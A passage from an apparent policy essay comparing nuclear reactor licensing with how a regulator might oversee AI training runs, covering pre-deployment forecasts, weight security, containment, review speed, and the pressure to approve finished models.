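In the hacking example, a regulator might permit the training run despite a 5% chance that the model would reach the level of concern. The regulator would then allow ordinary use only if the measured score stayed below a limit set in advance, or if the developer had shown that its safeguards could handle a stronger model. The forecast would matter less than it did in SB 1047, because the developer could no longer use it to skip testing the finished model.

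### Where the parallel fails

A half-built reactor has no fuel in it and can't melt down, so the regulator can wait until just before fuel loading to make its most important decision. AI training has no comparable point, because a model can do harm before anyone approves it for use, as the Hugging Face attack showed, and someone may steal its weights during training.

Some protections that reactor law can leave until the operating licence would therefore have to be in place when training starts. These include security for the weights and the containment that a safety case for reinforcement learning would require.

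The open questions also differ in how much can be learned about them in advance. TerraPower can study how sodium reacts with salt in a laboratory, without building the reactor. An AI developer can likewise test its containment without training the new model, but it can learn much less about the model's abilities that way.

Reactor licensing is also far too slow for AI. The NRC's technical review of Kemmerer took less than 18 months and finished nine months early, but a large training run may last only 90 days. An AI regulator would have to review most of the evidence in advance, perhaps by approving families of similar training recipes, as the FAA does with aircraft seats.

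The pressure to approve a finished product could be as strong as Douglas feared. OpenAI chose to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra after paying to train it, but a regulator would have to refuse a developer that wanted to release its model, possibly while competitors were releasing similar ones.

Refusal would also achieve less for an AI model than for a reactor. If the NRC denies a new plant its operating licence, the company has an expensive building with no fuel in it. An AI developer would still have the weights, which somebody could steal or run in secret, so the regulator would have to decide whether the developer could keep them.
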